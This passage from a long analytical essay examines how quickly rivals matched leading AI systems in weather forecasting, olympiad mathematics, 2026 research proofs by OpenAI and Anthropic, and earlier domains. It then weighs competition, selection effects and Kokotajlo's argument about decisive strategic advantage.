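| Pangu-Weather | November 2022 | July 2023 | 11% smaller Z500 error at five days |
| GraphCast | December 2022 | November 2023 | Better on 90% of measures |
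| FengWu | April 2023 | July 2025 | Useful Z500 forecasts to 10.75 days |
| FuXi | June 2023 | November 2023 | Useful Z500 forecasts to 10.5 days, against 9.25 |

A preprint is a paper that researchers post online before a journal has reviewed it. Using journal dates instead would misrepresent this race. The gap between Huawei and DeepMind would be four months instead of seven weeks, and FengWu would be 20 months behind GraphCast instead of less than four. Keisler's model would be missing from the sequence, since *Physics-Assisted and Topology-Informed Deep Learning for Weather Prediction* (2025) could still cite only the preprint.

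The Shanghai teams matched GraphCast independently. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) dates the release of GraphCast's code to July 2023, after both teams' papers had appeared. FuXi's developers did, however, follow DeepMind's published training schedule. Each team ran its own tests, and their ranking depends on the measure. FengWu did slightly better than FuXi on Z500, but FuXi's forecasts of temperature near the ground stayed useful for 14.5 days, compared with 11.5 for FengWu's.

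### Ahead of the trend but not of one another

*Anomaly correlation* measures how well a forecast's predicted departures from normal weather for the season match the real ones, and a forecast counts as useful here if its anomaly correlation is above 0.6. The FuXi paper reports that ECMWF's Z500 forecast was useful for 9.25 days and FuXi's for 10.5.

Google DeepMind puts the earlier rate of progress at one day per decade. At that rate, FuXi's extra day and a quarter equals about 12 years of progress, and FengWu's margin equals 15. These leads over the earlier trend are as large as Christiano's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, but learned models improved quickly as a group, and no team held a long lead over its rivals.

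The estimate in years is rough and probably too favorable to the learned models. All of these tests used past weather, and the networks started from ERA5, which is not available in time for a real forecast. The usual scores also favor overly smooth predictions, which forecasters would not want to issue.

### Blurred forecasts and GenCast

Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit a town, with winds of 40 metres per second, or miss it, leaving winds of 10. If a network predicts 40, its squared error is 0 or 900, which averages 450. If it predicts 25, the squared error is 225 either way. A network trained to reduce squared error therefore learns to predict 25, a wind speed that will not occur. Across a map, this blurs storms and fronts, and the blurring increases as the forecast looks further ahead.

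To check whether blurring explained GraphCast's success, Lam and colleagues smoothed both forecasts by the amount that most improved each one's scores. GraphCast still scored better on 88 percent of measures, so blurring did not explain most of its advantage. No similar check is available for the long-range gains of FengWu and FuXi, and some of those gains may come from smoother maps.

Weather agencies account for uncertainty by running an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts (called members) that start from slightly different conditions. ECMWF's ensemble, ENS, has 50 varied members. DeepMind built an ensemble with GraphCast, but its members were too blurry and too similar to one another, and it beat ENS on only 27 percent of measures.

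Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues solved this in *GenCast* (2023) with diffusion, the method also used in AlphaFold 3 and image generators. GenCast refines random noise into one sharp, plausible state of the weather 12 hours ahead, and takes 30 of these 12-hour steps to reach day 15. Different noise gives a different forecast. In the example above, about half the forecasts would predict 40 and half 10.

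The standard score for an ensemble is the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), for which lower is better:

CRPS = average of |x − y| − ½ × average of |x − x′|

Here y is what happened, and x and x′ are members' predictions, taken over all pairs of members. If every member predicts 25, the first term is 15 and the second is 0, so the score is 15. If half predict 40 and half predict 10, the first term is still 15, but the average difference between members is also 15, and the score falls to 7.5. The CRPS is therefore better for an ensemble whose predictions cover the real possibilities.

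GenCast had a better CRPS than ENS on 97.4 percent of 1,320 measures. It was also more useful for extremes. Price and colleagues compared the forecasts' value for deciding whether to prepare for exceptional heat the next day, when preparing costs a twentieth of the damage it would prevent. GenCast's forecasts were worth 1.9 times as much as ENS's.

Rivals again followed DeepMind with learned ensembles of their own. *FuXi-ENS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presented one five months after GenCast, and ECMWF described another, AIFS-CRPS, later in 2024. Both used CRPS in training, as did DeepMind's next model, FGN. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) explains that FGN uses 32 random numbers to shift the network's own settings instead of refining noise. The same shift applies everywhere, so the changes are consistent across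 the map. FGN clearly beat GenCast and ran eight times faster. Alet and colleagues also found that GenCast kept its advantage over ENS when it started from data available in real time, which answers one doubt about the earlier tests. They did not compare FGN with FuXi-ENS or AIFS-CRPS, so DeepMind's lead over those rivals is unknown.

### Why the models arrived together

Every team had the same training data, ECMWF's free ERA5 dataset, so a new team did not need its own satellites, weather stations or archive. FuXi's developers wrote that their study would not have been feasible without ECMWF's data.

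Public benchmarks also let teams see how far behind they were. WeatherBench (2020) set common tasks and scores, and *WeatherBench 2* (2023) extended it to the new high-resolution models. All the teams had the same target, ECMWF's forecast.

The network designs were mostly known. Keisler adapted a graph network that DeepMind researchers had published for simulating physical systems. NVIDIA, Huawei and Fudan used versions of the transformer that other researchers had developed for images. These existing designs needed only moderate changes, although some experts had still thought in 2021 that "a number of fundamental breakthroughs are needed" before AI could beat conventional forecasting.

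Training was cheap as well. Keisler's final run took five and a half days on one GPU and cost about $370. At the same hourly price, FourCastNet's run would have cost about $2,900 and FuXi's about $3,900. GraphCast used 32 of Google's TPU chips for four weeks. Huawei used the most computing, about 32 GPU-years for its four networks, but that was less than half of what Facebook used for ELF OpenGo. These figures leave out salaries and failed experiments, so the full projects cost more.

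Shared data alone cannot explain why several teams produced good weather models within months of each other. AlphaFold 2 also learned from public data, and its rivals entered the same contest, yet DeepMind finished far ahead in 2020. The most likely difference is that AlphaFold 2 needed a substantially new network, while a competent team could build a good weather model from published components.

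### Who leads in 2026

After learned models outperformed its forecasts, ECMWF put its own learned model, AIFS, into operation in February 2025 and an ensemble version that July, alongside its physics-based forecasts. Canadian researchers retrained DeepMind's GraphCast on their own country's analyses, and the US weather agency, NOAA, ran a version using American data. Both projects show that DeepMind's release was useful, but neither is an independent match, because both reused GraphCast.

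Google probably has the most accurate global model. *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) cites live evaluations by Brightband, an AI weather company, in which the model ranked first. Live tests are strong evidence because nobody can train a model on weather that has not happened yet, but the ranking does not show how large the lead is. Google also reports that, in the best case from its own tests, errors in WeatherNext 3's rain forecasts were 50 percent lower than those of physics-based models.

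NVIDIA and Microsoft have strong models too. NVIDIA reported in 2025 that FourCastNet 3 rivalled the best diffusion models and ran much faster. Microsoft's Aurora, published in *Nature* that year, beat several agencies' forecasts of tropical cyclone paths. Both results come from the developers and predate WeatherNext 3.

Storms are harder to predict than average weather, especially their strength. FourCastNet predicted the path of Hurricane Michael well but missed much of its sudden intensification. GraphCast predicted cyclone tracks better than ECMWF's main forecast from 18 hours to almost five days ahead, and FGN predicted them better than GenCast. In the 2025 Atlantic season, a preliminary comparison by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami found that DeepMind's cyclone model predicted tracks better than the leading physics-based models. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough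 in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports a gain of up to an extra day of warning. DeepMind released that model openly in August 2026, so rivals can catch up without developing an equally good model themselves.

Most learned models still start from an analysis produced by a physics-based system, but several teams are trying to remove that dependence. *FuXi Weather* (2024) describes a system that forecasts directly from observations and beats ECMWF's forecasts in places with few weather stations, such as central Africa. *WeatherNext 3* adds fresh satellite data to the usual analysis, which lets it issue a new forecast every hour. In November 2026, two months after Google launched WeatherNext 3, ECMWF announced real-time forecasts from AI-DOP, which also works directly from observations.

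## Mathematics: from AlphaProof to rival research results, 2024 to 2026

In July 2024 Google DeepMind was the only developer whose AI had reached medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later OpenAI matched Google's score at that year's contest, and several other teams were close behind. By autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing proofs of the same famous results within a day of each other.

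### The contest and the proof checker

The olympiad is a yearly contest for school students. It has two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42, and an incomplete proof can earn partial credit. About 8 percent of contestants win gold.

Most answers in mathematics are proofs, which someone has to read and judge. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer check them. It shows what remains to be proved, the user supplies a step, and Lean either rejects the step or updates what remains. For example, to prove that the square of every even number is even, the user writes the number as 2k and then has to show that (2k)² is twice some whole number. Supplying 2k² as that number leaves only (2k)² = 2 × 2k² to check.

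Lean checks only the statement it receives. If someone translates a problem wrongly, Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong problem.

### How AlphaProof learned

Few people write proofs in Lean, so DeepMind had little data to train AlphaProof on. It used a version of its Gemini language model to translate about a million problems written in ordinary language into Lean. Each problem could have many formal versions, and the total was 80 million statements, according to Nature Asia (2025). Wrong translations did little harm in training, because AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement and could learn from either result.

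AlphaProof treated proving as a game, using the AlphaZero method. The position was whatever remained to be proved, a move was a proof step, and the program won when Lean accepted the whole proof. A language model proposed steps and a tree search explored them. Training then made the model more likely to propose the steps in accepted proofs, so the program could solve harder problems in the next round.

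AlphaProof also trained during the contest. For each problem it hadn't solved, it generated variations and practised on them until it could prove the original. For a problem about all real numbers, a variation might cover only whole numbers.

A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled geometry. One part works out everything that follows from a diagram, and a language model suggests extra points to add when that isn't enough to solve the problem. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* reports that the system solved 84 percent of the olympiad's geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 54 percent for the first version.

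Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of the gold threshold. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest problem, which only five of 609 contestants solved.

DeepMind's systems worked under easier conditions than the students. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, though AlphaGeometry 2 needed only 19 seconds for its problem. DeepMind's score would have been lower under the students' time limit.

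### Rivals reach gold in 2025

At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, exactly the gold threshold, by solving the same five problems. Both were general language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced Google's result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

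| System | Announced | Result on the 2025 problems | Form of proof | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's unreleased model | 19 July 2025 | 35 points | Ordinary language | Three former medallists |
| Google's Gemini Deep Think | 21 July 2025 | 35 points | Ordinary language | Olympiad graders |
| ByteDance's Seed-Prover | July 2025 | 30 points in three days, a fifth full solution later | Lean | Olympiad graders for the 30 points |
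| Harmonic's Aristotle | 28 July 2025 | Five of six problems | Lean | Lean |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, open weights | November 2025 | Five of six problems | Ordinary language | DeepSeek's own experts |

The order of the first two announcements caused a quarrel. OpenAI published its result, marked by graders it had chosen, on the day of the closing ceremony. Demis Hassabis said Google had held its result back because the organisers had asked AI companies to let the students be recognised first. Harmonic, a Californian start-up, said it had agreed to wait a week. OpenAI replied that an organiser had asked it only to wait until after the ceremony.

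Google's researchers also objected that only the official marking scheme could establish a medal. The objection mattered because one lost point would have put OpenAI below gold. But OpenAI published its proofs, so other mathematicians could check them. The two-day gap does not show which company was ahead, since both models had worked on the same new problems that week.

A rival independently matched AlphaProof's 2024 result about a year later, though the olympiad takes place only once a year, so a rival may have been ready sooner. DeepMind did not publish AlphaProof's full method until November 2025, in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025). By then both OpenAI and Google had done better with general models that did not use Lean.

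DeepSeek's result is weaker evidence because the company tested its model four months after the problems and solutions became public. The gold-level models of July 2025 were well ahead of any model the public could use. MathArena, a project that tests released models on new contests, gave the best publicly available model about 13 points out of 42.

In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect olympiad scores of 42, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 42. Once systems get perfect scores, the olympiad can no longer measure a lead, because a much stronger system would get the same score.

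### The olympiad forecasts

In 2021 and early 2022, Yudkowsky and Christiano each estimated the chance that an AI would win olympiad gold by 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16 percent and Christiano said 8 percent. An AI did win gold by then, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour Yudkowsky's view by two to one, which is a modest update.

The forecasts were about when AI would win gold, not how many teams would win it. Progress was faster than Christiano expected, but it came from several companies at once, which better fits his view of crowded fields.

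### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or whether its speed can become infinite. OpenAI proved that the speed can become infinite if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. According to Wright's *The Fight Over OpenAI's Math Breakthrough* (2026), OpenAI described the model it used as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", its strongest public model at the time.

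The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of using their method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denied having seen that work.

The ideas could also have reached OpenAI through Codex, its coding tool. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, reports that mathematicians working on closely related results had used Codex for months, sometimes with unpublished drafts. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained the model on these drafts. OpenAI said its staff and agents had not looked at the researchers' private data, but at first it could not rule out that their anonymised usage data had helped to improve its models. It later said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could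 not have influenced the model.

Buckmaster's accusation could be partly right even if OpenAI never saw a draft. A rival who hears that a good mathematician is making progress with a particular method knows where to look, and a company with 10,000 agents can act on the hint within days. OpenAI's work may therefore have been independent in its details but not in its choice of approach, though the public evidence does not settle this.

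On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, made with heavy use of AI, that a fluid's speed can become infinite without any outside force. Terence Tao described the proof in a post that month, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. It is stronger than OpenAI's result for a smooth force, since a force of zero is also smooth. It came 73 days after OpenAI's proof, but Buckmaster and Alpöge had started before OpenAI published, so the gap doesn't measure how long they took to match it.

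### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. No other company had published anything on that scale. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that the model had solved under 10 percent of the problems OpenAI gave it.

One of the results concerned multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers. The usual school method takes about n³ steps. Mathematicians had lowered the exponent to about 2.3755 by 1990. In August 2026 Google DeepMind held the record, which Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) gives as 2.37117. OpenAI's October result was 2.25.

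At the average rate since 1990, that improvement would have taken about 1,000 years. This is mostly because progress had almost stopped, so the figure is a poor measure of OpenAI's lead over other companies. In late November OpenAI proved that 2.25 is the best possible exponent for methods built from ordinary arithmetic steps, so no rival can now show its strength by beating the record. Proving a published result again also brings little credit, which makes cases where two companies publish together unusually informative.

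In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 21 October 2026), Fortnow thought Claude was perhaps not as good at proving theorems as OpenAI's unreleased model, though better at writing them up. Fortnow could judge only what the companies had made public. Five days earlier, an unreleased Claude model had found an algorithm that refuted one of the main assumptions in Fortnow's field.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

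That assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The task is to find values that satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition has three parts, such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". With n variables there are 2^n combinations to try. The hypothesis was that even the best possible algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero, so its running time grows exponentially with n.

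OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main part of the algorithm's running time as

2^(O(n × log log n / √log n))

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c can hold. But the decline is extremely slow. With logarithms to base 2 and ignoring constants, the fraction is 0.75 when n is 2^64 and 0.5 when n is 2^256. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with this running time tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The result matters for theory but has no practical use.

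Anthropic posted its own refutation within about a day. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) says the model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and describes OpenAI's work as independent and concurrent.

If the date is right, Anthropic had its algorithm ten days before OpenAI's announcement, so the announcement cannot have prompted the discovery, though it may well have prompted Anthropic to publish. Only Anthropic can confirm the date, but the finished paper and its Lean proof support it, since the company would otherwise have had to produce both in a day. OpenAI's release of 6 October might have encouraged Anthropic to try hard problems in complexity theory, but it would not have shown how to solve this one.

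People also caught up quickly once they could read the proofs. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler version by 28 October.

### Two proofs on VP and VNP

Four weeks later the companies published even closer together. The problem came from Leslie Valiant, who asked in 1979 whether a quantity called the permanent is much harder to compute than the determinant. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are

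determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

Larger tables have many more terms, but the determinant and the permanent still differ only in their signs. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly because the minus signs allow shortcuts. Valiant conjectured that no such shortcut exists for the permanent. In technical terms, he conjectured that two classes of problems, VP and VNP, are different. Many experts saw this as a step towards the more famous P versus NP question, which remains open, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains.

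Both companies proved Valiant right on 23 November, American time. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) puts OpenAI's proof 3 hours and 47 minutes after Anthropic's. They proved that computing the permanent of an n by n table takes at least this many additions and multiplications:

- Anthropic: 2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))
- OpenAI: 2^(c × (log n)^(5/4))

The constant c is positive and can differ between the two bounds. Any fixed power of n can be written as 2^(k × log n), so both bounds eventually exceed it. With c set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, Anthropic's bound passes n³ when log n reaches 27, or n is about 134 million, while OpenAI's passes it when log n reaches 81. Anthropic's theorem is therefore somewhat stronger, although both bounds are far below the roughly 2^n steps of the best known method.

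OpenAI says it had its result by 6 November, according to WATTBA's *Ook OpenAI publiceert mogelijk bewijs voor VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The length of OpenAI's computer-checked proof also makes copying unlikely, since 440,000 lines would have been a lot to produce in under four hours. And a team working from Anthropic's paper would probably have reached Anthropic's stronger bound.

It is less clear how similar the two arguments are. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought on a first look that the techniques were similar, since both compress the problem and then use diagonalization, which constructs an object that differs from every item on a list. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. Some overlap would be natural even without contact, because both models were trained on the same mathematical literature.

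Anthropic's publication, however, very likely prompted OpenAI to release a proof it already had. If OpenAI had picked a random moment in the 30 days after 6 November, the chance of its release falling within four hours of Anthropic's would have been about 1 percent.

Results published hours apart can therefore have been found weeks apart, and in the opposite order. OpenAI published first on 3-SAT, but Anthropic may have found its algorithm earlier, and the reverse may be true for VP and VNP. Neither company has published a full record of when its models made these discoveries, so outsiders can say only that the two were probably within a few weeks of each other on both problems.

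## Do low competition and selection explain the leads?

Some AI teams stayed ahead for years, while rivals caught up with others within weeks. The amount of competition they faced may explain the difference. A domain is *contested* if at least one other well-funded team is pursuing the same result. The table lists the main leads in the order they began.

| Domain | Leader | Date | Well-funded rivals | Method public? | Leader continued? | Time to match | Independent match? |
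|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | IBM (Deep Blue) | May 1997 | None | Yes | No | About 5½ years | Yes |
| *Jeopardy!* | IBM (Watson) | January 2011 | None | In outline | No | Roughly 10 years, by general models | Yes |
| Go | DeepMind (AlphaGo) | March 2016 | Tencent | Yes | Until 2017 | 11–22 months | Yes |
| Two-player poker | Alberta, Carnegie Mellon | December 2016 | None, only universities | Yes | Until 2019 | 7 weeks, or 3½ years if DeepStack was weaker | Yes |
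| Go | DeepMind (AlphaGo Zero) | October 2017 | Tencent, Facebook | Yes | No | 6½–16 months | Yes |
| Chess | DeepMind (AlphaZero) | December 2017 | None, only volunteers | Yes | Briefly | 14–18 months | Yes |
| Proteins | DeepMind (AlphaFold) | December 2018 | None, only academics | Yes | Yes | At most 18 months | Yes |
| StarCraft II | DeepMind (AlphaStar) | January 2019 | Tencent, inspir.ai | Yes | Until late 2019 | 1–2 years, for one race | Yes |
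| Dota 2 | OpenAI (OpenAI Five) | April 2019 | None | Yes | No | No match in 7 years | – |
| Six-player poker | Brown and Sandholm (Pluribus) | July 2019 | None | Yes | No | No public match in 7 years | – |
| Driverless taxis | Waymo | October 2020 | Several | No | Yes | 20–22 months to a paid service | Yes |
| Proteins | DeepMind (AlphaFold 2) | December 2020 | None, only academics | After 7 months | Yes | Unknown, near-match in 7½ months | – |
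| Images | OpenAI (DALL-E 2) | April 2022 | Several | Mostly | Yes | 7 weeks | Yes |
| Weather | Huawei (Pangu-Weather) | November 2022 | Several | Yes | Unclear | 7 weeks | Yes |
| Video | OpenAI (Sora) | February 2024 | Several | In outline | Until 2026 | About 4 months | Probably |
| Proteins | DeepMind (AlphaFold 3) | May 2024 | Several | Yes | Yes, privately | 4–6 months, 2 years for antibodies | Mostly |
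| Olympiad mathematics | DeepMind (AlphaProof) | July 2024 | Several | After 16 months | Yes | 12 months | Yes |

### The argument from competition

Christiano thought DeepMind leapt ahead in Go because so few people had tried to build strong Go programs. That explanation suggests a more general argument:

1. Large leads arise where few well-funded teams compete.
2. Many well-funded teams compete in general AI.
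3. So large leads in narrow domains do not make a large lead in general AI likely.

The conclusion follows only if large leads are rare wherever many such teams compete. Otherwise one could still open in general AI.

At first sight, the table supports the argument. Nine of the 17 leads opened in contested domains. Rivals matched these in about eight months on average by the shorter estimate for each, and none of the longer estimates is much over two years. Four of the other eight leads went unmatched for more than five years.

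Nobody was trying to match the leading systems in Dota 2 and six-player poker, so the long waits for a rival result do not show that a team without rivals gets further ahead in ability.

It is fairer to compare the leads that new systems had when they first appeared. AlphaZero's lead in chess was far smaller than AlphaGo's in Go, since volunteers had already spent years improving chess engines. This fits the idea that competition shrinks leads, though not quite the argument above, because Stockfish had no rich company behind it.

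Low competition may make a large lead possible, but it isn't enough to produce one. In poker, no large company was competing, yet two university teams succeeded within weeks of each other.

Whether protein prediction is a counterexample to the low-competition explanation depends on how one counts competitors. DeepMind won the 2020 contest by a wide margin against dozens of other groups, but almost none of them were well-funded teams, and no academic group could easily put a large team of engineers on one program. Anyone who chooses how to count after seeing the result can make the explanation fit almost any case. This ambiguity matters less for general AI, which is crowded by either count.

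Waymo is the hardest case for the argument that low competition explains the leads. Rich American companies have trailed it for years, although Baidu's Apollo Go stayed close until 2026. Money does not always close a gap quickly, and rivals could not buy Waymo's years of testing or its permits. Competition shortens a lead most when a rival needs only a published paper and a large computing budget to catch up.

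### Why memory favours long leads

AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 are famous, but far fewer people remember that Huawei was the first company to beat the best physics-based weather forecast, because DeepMind followed within seven weeks. A list of AI leads made from memory will therefore include too many long ones. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises when people choose cases for a feature related to the question.

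The effect can be large even if no leader is better than any other. Suppose one team leads in each of ten domains, and the length of each lead is random, with an exponential distribution and a mean of eight months. The chance that a given lead lasts longer than *t* months is

P(lead > t) = e^(−t/8)

Half the leads end within five and a half months, and only 5 percent last more than two years. The longest of the ten has an average length of

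8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) = 23.4 months

This formula works because, under an exponential distribution, a lead that has already lasted a year is as likely to end next month as a new one. If ten leads are running, the first ends after 8/10 of a month on average, the second after another 8/9 of a month, and so on until only one is left, which lasts another eight months.

On average, the three longest leads would last about 23, 15 and 11 months. Someone who remembered only those three would put the typical lead at 17 months, twice the true figure.

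Luck and selective memory could therefore explain leads as long as AlphaGo's, but not leads of seven years. If the mean lead is eight months, the chance that any of ten leads lasts seven years is about 1 in 3,600. The leads in Dota 2 and six-player poker need another explanation, and the obvious one is that no one else was trying.

### Problems that suit a leap

Laboratories also choose their problems. In slides for a Nobel lecture, Hassabis (2024) listed what makes a problem suitable for AI:

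- a "massive combinatorial search space"
- a clear objective to optimise against
- plenty of data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both.

In the University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis describes all of DeepMind's work on games and science as making such a search "tractable".

These features also make a large, visible lead more likely. Brute force fails in a huge search space, so the older programs may still be far from the best possible. With a clear objective, the team can check every day whether its changes are working, and outsiders can later measure how far ahead it is. With a simulator, a rich laboratory can use its computing power to generate training data, as DeepMind did in Go, instead of spending years collecting examples.

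Leads in domains with an agreed score and a simulator are a poor guide to domains without them. Much of the work that companies want from general AI has neither. Mathematics and programming are exceptions, because a computer can check a proof or run a test.

Hassabis gave this list after DeepMind's successes, so it may be a better description of the problems that worked out than of how DeepMind chose them. StarCraft II had the same features, but DeepMind stopped working on it without reaching superhuman play.

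### What happens when the leader stops

IBM dismantled Deep Blue, DeepMind retired AlphaGo and OpenAI stopped training OpenAI Five. Stopping can distort the time to match in either direction.

Retiring a program can lengthen its lead by removing the reward for catching up. A team that equals a retired program gets little publicity and cannot prove its success by playing a match against it.

If the leader stops improving its system and rivals carry on, they catch up sooner. A rival that is 100 points behind and gains 100 points a year matches the leader's old system in one year. If the leader gains 50 points a year in the meantime, the rival needs two years to draw level. In Go, DeepMind already had a much stronger version by the time Tencent matched the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol.

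The time rivals took to match a leader is therefore a poor guide to how long a determined leader could stay ahead. Waymo kept improving its service and is still ahead of its American rivals after six years.

### The search for three-year leads

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one AI project could get far ahead even if many projects were making progress. He reasoned that if AI caused change 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of four months to three years would be worth about 30 years at the older pace. A country with a 30-year lead in that era could have conquered the rest of the world. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single AI project would gain this kind of power at 30 percent or more.

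In response to the common objection that no project can out-invent everyone else combined, Kokotajlo argued that a project does not need to, because it can use everything others publish while keeping its own discoveries secret. Suppose the leader makes 12 discoveries a month, its nearest rival makes 10, and the rest of the world publishes 100. After a year, the leader can use 1,344 discoveries and the rival 1,320. The leader's advantage grows every month, although it makes only about a tenth of all discoveries.

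But with the same numbers, such a lead grows slowly. The rival gains 110 discoveries a month, so it reaches the leader's total about a week later. If nobody published anything, the leader would be 2.4 months ahead after a year and would need five years of secrecy to get a full year ahead. The lead could grow faster because discoveries can speed up further research, an effect Kokotajlo noted the simple model leaves out, and because one secret may be worth more than a hundred published results.

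Kokotajlo also called a one-year gap normal for technology projects. The average gap in contested AI domains was close to that, at eight months. But in most of those domains, the leader had published its method. Waymo and AlphaProof are the clearest exceptions, and their rivals took 20 and 12 months to catch up.

Kokotajlo then asked readers for examples of companies or research projects at least three years ahead of their nearest competitors, excluding niches where nobody else wanted to compete. The suggestions included Google's search engine and Xerox PARC, the laboratory that developed Ethernet and the desktop-style graphical interface in the 1970s. These examples rested mostly on impressions. One reader warned that an efficient product may result from good design or weak competitors rather than from technology that others lack.

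Another reader replied that it is often hard to tell whether a team is far ahead or has gone off on a tangent. NASA could seem 50 years ahead at sending people to the Moon, but for most of that time nobody was competing with it. Well-funded competitors may be waiting to see whether the result is worth having.

History has clear examples of such tangents. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the Great Eastern, a nineteenth-century steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. On a simple extrapolation, it was about 400 years ahead of the trend, and nobody built a larger ship for about 40 years. But it apparently never filled its cargo holds, and it lost money for years. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, while the previous record Grace found was about one mile. Germany built the gun to frighten Parisians,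 and armies may have been able to build something like it much earlier but seen no use for it.

OpenAI Five resembles the Great Eastern in this respect, but AlphaFold 2 does not, because biologists badly wanted accurate protein structures and other groups kept trying to predict them.

### How rare large leads are

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) offers a rough base rate for leads over trend. It examined 38 technological trends and found ten events that clearly put a technology more than a century ahead of schedule. About a third of the trends contained such a jump, but the researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to jump, so they treat their rates as a loose upper limit. Only 1.4 percent of new data points in these trends were clear jumps of a century or more.

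A jump of this size is weak evidence of how far behind the rivals are. The first atomic bombs were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight, but the Soviet Union matched them in four years, with help from spies. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was more than a century ahead of the trend in speed, but several other crews were preparing to make the same flight.

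Figures on ordinary products come closer to measuring how long rivals take to match a leader. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, studied 46 major new products and measured how long the first seller had the market to itself. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products from 1967 to 1986. A competitor can enter a market with an inferior product, so a true match may have taken longer. By this standard, three-year leads used to be ordinary, and AI developers catch up unusually fast, partly because they seldom have to build a factory first.

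### How often two teams make the same discovery

Researchers who study simultaneous discovery ask a related question, whether someone else would have had the idea anyway. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he held that all discoveries are in principle multiple and that those made only once are the "residual cases" that need explaining. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley similarly concludes from surveys of hundreds of significant technologies that two or more teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time.

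If that is right, long leads should be rare. But lists of ties have the same fault as lists of famous leads. As Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out, they show that ties happen without showing how often. Clancy collects studies that start from a whole population of ideas, and these find far fewer ties:

- In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 percent.
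- In structural biology, two or more teams independently worked out the structure of the same or a closely related protein in 2.9 percent of cases. Researchers there usually deposit their results in a shared database before they publish, so the count is nearly complete.
- Among US patent applications, the rate was about 0.02 percent.

Important ideas have more discoverers. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 and found that in 72 cases (38 percent), more than one inventor succeeded or came close, apparently independently. This rate is probably the better guide to the methods behind AI leads, since developers knew that the problems were important. Even so, most of the major inventions had only one team that succeeded or came close, though others may have given up after hearing that someone had beaten them.

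Clancy also estimates how long it would take others to find a lost idea. If they have a 2 to 3 percent chance of finding it each year, the chance that nobody finds it within 20 years is between 54 and 67 percent. For an important idea with a yearly chance of 10 percent, that falls to 0.9^20, or 12 percent, though the average wait is still ten years.

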